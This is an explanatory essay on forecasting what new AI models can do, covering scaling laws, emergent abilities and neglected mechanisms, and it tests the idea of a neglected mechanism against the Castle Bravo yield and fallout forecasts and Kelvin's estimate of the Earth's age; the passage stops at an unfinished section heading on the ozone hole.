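# Neglected mechanisms and capability surprises in forecasting what new AI models can do

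## How capability forecasts are made and how they can fail

Capability forecasting means predicting what an AI model will be able to do before its developers have trained it. Developers use these forecasts to decide how to spend a training budget, and governments and economists want them for regulation and planning. A capability here is whatever people can get a model to do, and the evidence for it is the model's success on a defined set of tasks.

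Some capability forecasts have missed by a wide margin. One explanation, which writers on AI take from the history of engineering, is that the forecasters left out an important cause. Their usual example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose explosion was far larger than its designers had predicted. Judging whether surprises in AI happen for the same reason requires knowing what goes into a capability forecast and how else it can go wrong.

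### Training a model and measuring it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large corpus. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

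Post-training covers all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) suggests that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it.

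Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses each time it answers. Using more of it can raise the success rate without further training. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning or try again. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, examined repeated attempts at programming problems. The chance that at least one attempt passed rose in a regular way with the number of attempts, and extra attempts had a stronger effect in models trained with more compute. There is therefore no single answer to what a model can do until the number of attempts, the tools and the prompt are fixed. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools and further training.

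Researchers measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The meaning of a score depends on that rule. For example, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in the test text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, the loss on that token is 2.30, and at 50% it is 0.69. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

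### From computing power to loss

Pretraining loss is useful to forecasters because it falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. In its simplest version it reads:

L(C) = E + A/C^a

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. L(C) is the loss that a well-tuned model should reach with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates it with the entropy of natural text. Several words could reasonably come next in most sentences, so even a perfect predictor could not always pick the one the writer chose. A sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

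To find E, A and a, researchers train a series of small models and fit the curve to the results. Many different models can use the same amount of compute, such as a large one trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the lowest loss at each level of compute, so the curve describes only the best use of that compute.

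For example, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports fitted values of E = 1.030, A = 60.894 and a = 0.084 for the training method used by OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. With these values, the formula gives the following results for three budgets.

| Training compute (operations) | A/C^a | Loss L(C) | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
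| 10^19 | 1.54 | 2.57 | 7.6% |
| 10^20 | 1.27 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| 10^21 | 1.05 | 2.08 | 12.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^-0.084, or about 0.82. The first tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.27 and the next by only 0.22. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) derive from the same curve that halving the removable part takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, where a is the exponent. With a = 0.084, that is roughly 3,800 times as much.

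The forecaster then reads the curve's value at the planned model's budget, which is usually well beyond that of the largest model in the fit. Zhao and Ren caution that an exponent describes the family of models that the researchers measured, over the interval in which they measured it. New training data or a new training procedure can change both the floor and the slope. Even if nothing changes, a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast as the distance from the measured runs increases.

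Developers can do a good deal to make these assumptions true. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI built its training system to behave predictably across scales, then accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with thousands of times less compute. Those smaller models shared GPT-4's training method, the condition that Zhao and Ren's warning concerns.

### From loss to task success

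A loss of 2.08 is little help in judging whether a model can write working software. To convert loss into a benchmark score, forecasters usually plot existing models' scores against their losses and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Weak models score at chance, strong ones score near the maximum, and scores rise in between. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this practice assumes that the average loss on a test text is enough to predict the score on every task, and that the logistic curve is the right one.

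Pretraining loss has some merit as a basis for forecasts. Compute alone is a poorer guide, since models trained with equal compute on different data can get different scores, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found on tests of commonsense and reasoning. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to perform alike, even when they differed in size or in how much text they were trained on.

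But the same three researchers then re-examined 46 tasks from one of those studies and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models are called emergent abilities. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. One training corpus looked better than another when the researchers used web text, but worse when they used computer code. The data come from only two research projects, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods may reduce some of this irregularity. Still, a forecaster who assumes smooth improvement on a task nobody has checked will probably be wrong.

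Errors also accumulate, because a mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score and combines with any error in the S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues therefore argue that it is better to fit benchmark scores directly to compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) call such methods "one-step" and those that use an intermediate quantity "two-step". The intermediate quantities they use are a rating from human comparisons of models and a general factor extracted from many benchmarks. A one-step forecast has fewer sources of error, but it still assumes that the relationship between compute and scores in earlier models will hold for the next one.

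Both kinds of forecast can miss what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Models with similar pretraining loss can therefore differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to models of GPT-4o's generation and knew o3's pretraining loss would have predicted a score close to GPT-4o's.

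### Theory, model and calculation

That hypothetical forecaster would have erred in what the forecast was about, not in the arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about very unlikely disasters rather than AI, gives a way to classify such errors. It divides the argument behind any prediction into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong even if the other two are right.

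Ord and colleagues illustrate the division between theory, model and calculations with an asteroid that might hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to this case. It contains the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and reflects decisions about which bodies to include and whether their inner structure matters. The calculations use the model to produce a probability of impact. Ord and colleagues don't require a theory or model to be perfectly true, only adequate, meaning that it predicts the features of interest as precisely as the question requires. They give the Castle Bravo prediction as an example of a model that failed although its designers understood the theory.

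In a capability forecast, the theory would be the general belief that loss follows a power law and that ability tracks loss. The forecasting model is the particular set of factors included, which might be compute and data but not reinforcement learning. The calculation is fitting the curve and reading off the prediction.

Ord and colleagues draw a consequence about probabilities. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the argument in the report is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, so that P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. Then:

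P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose also that the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The sum is

P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

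How seriously to take the result depends on the two guesses. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. They count about 30 steps in a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. They admit that they have much less support for the other guess, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that chance is one in a million instead, allowing for a flaw only doubles the final estimate, to two in a billion.

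They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability as raise it. That is true in general, but in their example it raises the estimate because the original figure was so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers an estimate that is extremely close to one.

This limits what AI forecasters can take from the formula. It is relevant to a claim that the next model has practically no chance of, say, completing a certain kind of cyberattack. It gives no reason to raise a forecast that the model will score around 60% on a benchmark. The irregular tasks that Lourie and colleagues found suggest that the chance of a flaw in such a forecast is far higher than one in a thousand, but the flaw could make the forecast either too high or too low, so the sensible response is to widen the range.

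Physicists have tried to estimate how much wider error bars should be to allow for unknown unknowns. Ordinary error bars hold only if the underlying model is true, as Hatfield (2022) notes in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*. He defines an unknown unknown as anything that the modelling leaves out and nobody otherwise anticipated, and he applies two published methods of allowing for it to several case studies. The methods usually about doubled the central uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. They compare independent ways of measuring the same thing, which forecasters of a new AI model seldom have.

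### Telling a neglected mechanism from other failures

A neglected mechanism is a real cause of the outcome that the forecast left out or treated as negligible. In the Oxford scheme, this omission is a flaw in the theory or in the model, depending on whether anyone could have known about the cause at the time. Forecasts also miss for other reasons, and the misses look alike from the outside. For example, a forecaster might predict that a new AI model will score between 55% and 65% on a mathematics benchmark, and it might then score 85%.

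If the developer had added a long stage of reinforcement learning and the forecast left it out, the forecaster neglected a mechanism. If the forecast included reinforcement learning but assumed a tenth of the real amount, the forecaster had the right cause but the wrong value. In the asteroid example, the first mistake corresponds to forgetting the pull of another planet, and the second to getting the asteroid's mass wrong. Hatfield similarly distinguishes estimates that are quantitatively wrong, which have the right form but a bad bias, from those that are qualitatively wrong. The distinction isn't sharp, because treating a cause as negligible amounts to giving it a value near zero. It is still useful because better data on a known cause can correct a wrong value but won't reveal a missing cause.

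The forecaster may also have made a calculation error. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets.

An apparent surprise may also come from a change in the measurement rather than in the model. For example, the published score may come from an easier version of the benchmark, or allow ten attempts where the forecaster assumed one. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same question set, CommonsenseQA, and found a clean trend in one and an up-and-down pattern in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. Measurement changes can also affect loss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's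 published loss figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which would alter the figures without any change in ability.

The remaining fault is poor judgement. A forecaster may account for all the relevant causes and do the arithmetic correctly, but still shade the answer towards what seems respectable. Ord and colleagues describe a version of this called expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wanted or expected. They think it is most dangerous when someone has to choose among several imperfect models. Poor judgement can also lead a forecaster to leave out a cause, so a single forecast may have both faults.

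To call a miss a case of a neglected mechanism, then, takes more than a surprising result and a plausible story. It takes four things:

1. Someone made a forecast before the result was known.
2. The result fell outside the range that the forecast gave.
3. The forecast left out a real cause, or treated it as negligible.
4. Evidence shows that restoring the cause closes the gap between forecast and result.

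Requiring a prior forecast already excludes many cases. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, the new abilities may have astonished people, but they contradicted no forecast. Requiring the forecast to include a range excludes more cases, because a forecaster who gives a single number with no margin has not said what would count as a miss.

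Closing the gap is the hardest condition to meet. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected cause and see whether the old forecast then comes true. For a frontier model that is extremely expensive, and outside researchers have no access to the training system. Comparing successive models does not isolate the cause, because developers change many things at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that heavier reinforcement learning, greater inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 holds pretraining loss roughly fixed, which most comparisons do not, but it still does not show how much each of those three changes contributed to the gain. Hindsight makes the problem worse. Every forecast omits countless things, so after a miss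 it is easy to find an omission that would explain the direction of the error, and adding an adjustable term nearly always improves the fit to existing results.

Researchers can do better at small scale. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law predicts loss by adding one term for model size to another for the amount of training text, treating their effects as independent. The OpenEuroLLM researchers saw that the law consistently underestimated how much extra text helped large models. They switched to a formula that couples the two terms, and the typical error on a larger model kept out of the fit fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056. *Skaling* (2026), which introduced the coupled formula, reports a similar gain on 112 expensive held-out runs, with an average error of 0.60%, 3.9 times smaller than Chinchilla's. The coupled formula also beat a rival with far more adjustable terms, so flexibility alone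 does not explain the improvement. Including the omitted interaction removed most of the error on runs that had played no part in choosing it. However, the error was tiny to begin with, and it concerned loss in small models, which is very different from an unexpected ability in a frontier model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a test that comes closer to measuring capabilities. They took the publicly known training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Varying recipe and data separately let them separate the contributions of each to progress. Better data had made training compute 12 times as effective, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as effective. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, the smallest budget in the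 table above, and they studied only pretraining.

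## The Castle Bravo test and the dispute over its explanation

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device code-named Bravo on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was the first shot of a test series called Operation Castle. Its designers at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had expected it to release about 6 megatons of energy, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 megatons, which is still the largest yield of any American nuclear explosion.

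Accounts of the forecast yield differ slightly. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. Most of the difference arises because the planners assigned each shot in the series both a probable yield and a wider range, which for Bravo was 4 to 8 megatons.

The designers had some reason for confidence. They expected Mike, an American thermonuclear test in 1952, to yield 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and it yielded 10.4. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history drawn from the records of the task force that ran the tests, describes this forecast.

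Bravo's radioactive debris fell on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received excessive doses, and the task force had to evacuate Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. Radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap about five hours after the explosion. According to Brookings, many people mistook it for snow, played in it and ate it. The fallout also reached servicemen working on the operation and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes a May 1954 petition in which Marshall Islanders asked for an end to nuclear tests in the area. Public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

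### Why the fallout reached inhabited islands

The task force had forecast the yield, the wind and the behaviour of the debris separately, and not all of these forecasts failed. People often attribute the disaster to the yield, reasoning that the bomb was too big and so the fallout went too far.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on 31 March 1954 that the wind had shifted south of the predicted line and put the islands in the fallout's path. The task force's scientists disagreed. Their review found that the winds at the heights that mattered had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal forecast error, though unluckily in the wrong direction. Winds at lower levels differed more, but debris spent only an hour or two at those levels before it sank into the trade winds, which carried it back towards Bikini and away from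 the inhabited atolls.

Bravo's yield made the contamination worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been in danger anyway. Their main evidence is Union, a later shot in the series, which produced about 7 megatons, close to what the designers had expected of Bravo. Ten minutes after Union exploded, its cloud was 45 miles wide and still growing quickly. Kunkle and Ristvet call this not greatly different from Bravo, but that understates the difference, since they put Bravo's cloud at 75 miles after the same time. They add that every Castle shot at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, though measurable contamination can be slight. It seems safe to say that a Bravo of the expected size would have contaminated the atolls, but how badly is less clear.

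The planners' forecast of where the debris would fall from failed outright. In the tropics, the stratosphere begins at about 60,000 feet, and its air mixes so little that fine dust can stay up for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883. After the Mike test, monitors could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. The planners thought the rest had probably lodged in the stratosphere and would come down slowly and harmlessly. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives a simpler explanation. Mike produced a great deal of fallout, but it blew over open sea, and the monitoring stations all seem to have been on islands.

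For Bravo, the planners assumed that dangerous debris would fall from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. Most of their other assumptions were cautious. They counted 12 hours of fallout where past experience suggested 6. They included smaller particles than researchers had thought necessary in earlier studies, which doubled the size of the exclusion area, and they allowed for more sideways spreading. These margins all applied to the column, so they could not make up for a source of debris that the planners had left out.

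Bravo's fireball sucked up millions of tons of pulverized coral and carried it into the stratosphere, where the cloud spread to about 100 miles wide. The larger particles fell out quickly, from a source several times wider than the planners had assumed, and within five hours potentially lethal fallout was reaching the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, wrote that the theory of no significant stratospheric fallout was "not substantiated by the facts of BRAVO."

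This forecast meets all four conditions for a neglected mechanism. The task force predicted before the shot that the inhabited atolls would be safe, but they were not. It had treated fallout from the stratosphere as negligible. In July 1953, Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had reported possible fallout from the cloud's upper part. The planners expected any such debris to take more than 12 hours to land and to be too weak and scattered to matter.

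The evidence on the fourth condition is unusually good. Within a week of the test, analysts added the upper part of the cloud to the calculation, and the predicted fallout then covered the inhabited atolls. That alone proves little, because they already knew fallout had reached those atolls. Three groups later reconstructed the whole fallout pattern but disagreed about where in the cloud the radioactivity had been. Navy scientists attributed about 90% of the fallout to the upper cloud, while an Air Force group placed 80% of the radioactivity in the stem. All three reconstructions matched the readings from the islands reasonably well, so those readings could not establish which was right. Better evidence came from Yankee, another large shot fired two months after Bravo. Oceanographers sampled the open sea after it and found a fallout pattern that fits the Navy's account but not the Air Force's.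 In 1956, aircraft flew into the clouds of later tests and measured radiation 5 to 10 times stronger in the head than in the stem.

Months before Bravo, Navy scientists scaled up the fallout from a small surface explosion in Nevada, and their forecast left the inhabited atolls well clear. Scientists repeated the extrapolation after the test using Bravo's true yield, and the atolls were still clear, so the yield error could not explain the fallout by itself. This contradicts the claim by Norair Lulejian, the Air Force officer behind the stem theory, that such scaling would have shown the danger and stopped the test. The Nevada explosion was more than 13,000 times smaller than Bravo and took place over dry desert instead of wet coral, and correcting the yield could not account for effects that had not appeared in Nevada.

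Kunkle and Ristvet are not neutral. One worked for Los Alamos and the other for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and they acknowledge that the task force kept its records partly to protect the government from legal claims. Wellerstein is much harsher. He thinks the disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainties about yield and weather, and he blames hubris and incompetence. His judgement is compatible with their account of the physical cause. The planners had exploded a similar device over a similar reef 16 months earlier and had drawn the wrong conclusion when nobody found the debris.

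### The lithium explanation and its use as a warning

Bravo's fuel contained two isotopes, or forms, of lithium. The usual explanation of the yield is that the designers treated one of them, lithium-7, as inert when it was not.

Ord and colleagues rely on this story when they class Bravo as a failure of the model rather than the theory. In their telling, the model omitted lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They think the case is notable because the mistake happened in a hard science, during a very serious experiment that everyone knew had high stakes. If scientists in those conditions can overlook the main source of an explosion's energy, nobody assessing a less well understood risk can be sure of having included everything.

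*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay that was originally a talk about the risks of superintelligence, opens with Castle Bravo and the lithium explanation. Nielsen, a physicist, worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s alongside Stirling Colgate, who had run the 3,000-person team that took Bravo's measurements. Nielsen generalizes from Bravo to asbestos, DDT, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, calling them all instances of "the Castle Bravo problem", meaning "dangerous capabilities, latent in nature, which we didn't sufficiently understand until too late."

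The capabilities in that phrase are those of materials and technologies. Nielsen mainly worries that a superintelligence would discover new capabilities of this kind, including cheap ways to cause enormous destruction, 10 or 100 times faster than people have. A language model scoring higher than its developers predicted is a different problem, although the two would overlap if the unexpected ability were, for example, designing viruses. Citing Bravo as a warning about the next model's abilities therefore stretches Nielsen's point and also assumes that the lithium story is true.

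Nielsen also describes a calculation that physicists got right. In 1946 they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. He is glad that their mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere.

### The 2024 revision

The bomb's designers may not have misjudged the lithium, or at least not in a way that mattered much. Bates and Chadwick (2024), both of Los Alamos, say flatly in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the lithium explanation is false. Most of their article is a history of early laboratory measurements of lithium, and they discuss Bravo only at the end.

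Bates and Chadwick concede much of the old story. Before the test, nobody had studied the relevant lithium-7 reaction in detail, and the designers' calculations treated it very crudely. In the months after the test, Los Alamos sharply raised its estimate of how readily the reaction occurs. The explanation may have taken hold because, in the summer of 1954, the laboratory had both an explosion more than twice as large as predicted and a new result about the fuel that would have raised the predicted yield. This is a guess, and they do not offer it themselves.

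They dispute the size of the effect. Los Alamos recently recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had not contributed very significantly to the yield. Because this contradicted the explanation accepted for decades, they asked Livermore, the country's other main nuclear design laboratory, for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results.

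Bates and Chadwick have no firm alternative explanation. They speculate that the fault lay elsewhere in the pre-test calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Weapons work was moving so fast in the mid-1950s that few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy. They write that the real reason may never be fully understood.

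Outsiders cannot check the calculation because it is in an internal Los Alamos report. Bates and Chadwick publish no figure for lithium-7's share of the yield, and "not very significantly" could cover a range of values. Livermore's agreement is weaker evidence if the two laboratories' codes rely on the same physical data or if both started from the same description of the device. The article does not settle how much they shared.

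Bates and Chadwick trace the older account to internal Los Alamos documents and two well-known histories, Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* and Bruce Tarter's *The American Lab*. Rhodes's source was Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who was in the Pacific for the Castle tests and later directed the laboratory. Agnew was well placed to know what his colleagues believed had happened, but their belief is weaker evidence of what actually happened. Bates and Chadwick cite no calculation showing that the original forecast would have been 15 megatons if it had included lithium-7.

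Even before the revision, some people doubted that the designers had simply overlooked lithium-7. In 2013 a reader of Wellerstein's article quoted a passage from Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb*, according to which the designers realized their mistake and sent a last-minute warning that reached the test site too late. Wellerstein found this curious. He believed they had been unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and must at least have done preliminary calculations, so "ignored" could not be the right word.

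On balance, the revision is more credible than the lithium explanation. It comes from people with access to the codes and records, and a second laboratory reached the same result. It also doesn't benefit Los Alamos, which loses a simple explanation for its most famous mistake. But until Los Alamos publishes the calculation, the lithium explanation is in serious doubt rather than refuted.

### The yield forecast and the four conditions

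The yield forecast meets the first condition because the designers made it before the test. Whether it meets the second is less clear than the usual account suggests. The result of 15 megatons was far outside the range of 4 to 8, but the designers had also given the task force an upper limit, at its request, on 18 February 1954, less than two weeks before the shot. They described this as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations." According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers and the task force's scientists thought the maximum could be as large as 15 megatons. The previous December, William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had told his staff to set safe distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

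The yield was far above the planning forecast but roughly at the upper limit of the safety forecast. It was reasonable to produce both, since the task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. But anyone who later judges how well the yield was forecast will reach a different conclusion depending on which forecast they use. The same is true when a developer publishes a best guess about a new model and separately prepares for something worse.

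The lithium explanation may not meet the third and fourth conditions. If the new calculations are right, adding lithium-7 back to the forecast does not close the gap between the predicted and actual yield, so the fourth condition fails. The third also becomes doubtful, because an effect that contributed little to the yield did not cause the surprise, even though the designers treated the reaction crudely.

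Some other omission may still have been responsible. But if the fault was in the equations of state, as Bates and Chadwick suggest, the designers could have included the right factor with the wrong value, and so neglected no mechanism. Ord and colleagues could still class Bravo as a model failure, because a model with bad inputs can also be inadequate, but their reason, that the model was too narrow, would no longer hold. Nielsen would lose an opening example but not much of his argument, which also rests on asbestos, DDT and other cases. He has already corrected another engineering story in the same essay, about the windows of an early jet airliner.

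The evidence that the planners neglected fallout from the stratosphere does not depend on lithium or on knowing why the yield was so high. The fallout forecast is a better example of a neglected mechanism than the yield, although writers on AI rarely use it.

### The other shots of 1954

Other shots in the series also missed their predicted yields, though the lithium story makes Bravo look like the only failure. The table lists the shots in firing order, with the actual yields published by the Defense Nuclear Agency. The predictions are the probable yields that planners assigned before the series began, except for Yankee. Bravo's success made the original Yankee device obsolete, so the task force fired a substitute, and the table shows the prediction for the substitute.

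| Shot | Predicted yield (megatons) | Actual yield (megatons) | Actual divided by predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bravo | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 | 6.9 | about 2 |
| Yankee | just under 10 | 13.5 | about 1.4 |
| Nectar | 2–3 | 1.69 | 0.6–0.8 |

The forecasts for two later shots were further off than Bravo's. Romeo, the next shot, exceeded its predicted yield by a slightly larger factor, and Koon produced about a ninth of what the planners expected. Both yields were outside the planners' ranges, which were 1.5 to 7 megatons for Romeo and roughly 0.3 to 2.5 for Koon. Nectar's yield was lower than predicted but within its range of 1 to 5 megatons.

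The four largest explosions all exceeded their predicted yields, which suggests that the forecasts shared some fault. That fault could have been an error about lithium-7, since a mistake about the fuel could affect several devices. It could equally have been bad equations of state or another weakness in methods the designers reused. The pattern therefore does not favor either the old explanation or the new one. Six shots are also a very small sample, and the devices differed from one another.

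Koon's low yield is harder to explain by an overlooked source of energy, because such a source could only have made the explosion larger. Koon was a Livermore device, while Bravo came from Los Alamos, and there is no reason to expect one cause to explain both errors. In both cases, the predicted range was too narrow. A forecaster who had learned only about the lithium reaction from Bravo would have raised the next predictions, which would have helped with Romeo but made the error on Koon worse. Wider ranges would have helped with both.

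The task force did learn from Koon's result that a device planned for a later shot would not work as intended, and it cancelled that test even though the device was ready to fire.

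## Other cases of omitted causes, in both directions

Besides Castle Bravo, Ord and colleagues discuss Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, another famous estimate that failed because it omitted a cause. The usual explanation of this failure is also doubtful, but here anyone can check it because Kelvin published his whole calculation.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed that the Earth began as uniformly hot rock and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. Heat passes slowly through solid rock, so at first only a thin outer skin cools. As the skin thickens, temperature rises less steeply with depth, so Kelvin could use temperatures measured underground to estimate how long the Earth had been cooling. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to finding a roast turkey in a freezer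 and using the temperatures just under its skin to estimate how long it has been there.

His equation amounts to:

t = T²/(πκG²)

Here t is the age, T is the starting temperature, κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. In 1863 Kelvin used a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of 36°C per kilometre, and got 96 million years. He gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years to allow for uncertain measurements, and later lowered his estimate to about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than 11 times the top of his range.

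Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of his assumptions, and his range did not allow for errors in them. He assumed that the Earth was rigid, that its properties were the same throughout, and that it had no undiscovered source of energy. Better measurements would not have helped, since the same equation with modern values gives 24 to 96 million years.

Most accounts blame the last of these. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radioactive decay releases heat. The physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on this the next year and saw Kelvin in the audience. To placate him, Rutherford said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age only on condition that nobody found a new source of heat. Rutherford told the story for years afterwards.

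*John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, GSA Today, 2007) tested this explanation by adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation, which made almost no difference. Radioactive decay produces about half as much heat as now flows out of the Earth, but that heat is produced throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres or so. Radioactivity therefore adds a few milliwatts per square metre to the surface flow, which is measured at 40 to 80.

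John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, had found the real error in 1894 and published it in *Nature* the following year. If the interior is partly fluid, hot material circulates and carries heat up from great depths. The solid outer layer then stops thickening, and the ground near the surface stays warm for far longer. Perry calculated that with a solid layer 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, the measured temperatures would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

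Perry's correction shows that the surface temperatures hardly limit the Earth's age, and later calculations of convection support this. The correction does not predict an age of 4.5 billion years, but it removes the contradiction, which radioactivity does not. *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, a letter in Physics Today, makes the same diagnosis and adds that even an Earth with no radioactive heat would very likely convect.

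Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because studies of the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth are as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock can be rigid over a few hours and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin's answer, published in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, was that new measurements gave no reason to think rock conducts heat better when hot. This addressed one of Perry's arguments for better heat transfer but not convection.

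Ord and colleagues call Kelvin's error a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew about radioactivity. If the cause was convection, it was a failure of the model, because the physics was familiar and many geologists already supposed that the interior was fluid, since they thought mountain ranges floated on it. Ord and colleagues use both Kelvin and Bravo to illustrate neglected causes, but specialists now dispute their explanations of the two cases. The paper's general argument about flawed reasoning does not depend on either case.

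Kelvin also had what looked like independent confirmation from the Sun, which he calculated could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. The agreement between the two estimates strengthened his confidence, although each left out a different cause. The solar estimate did omit an energy source, nuclear fusion.

### The ozone hole

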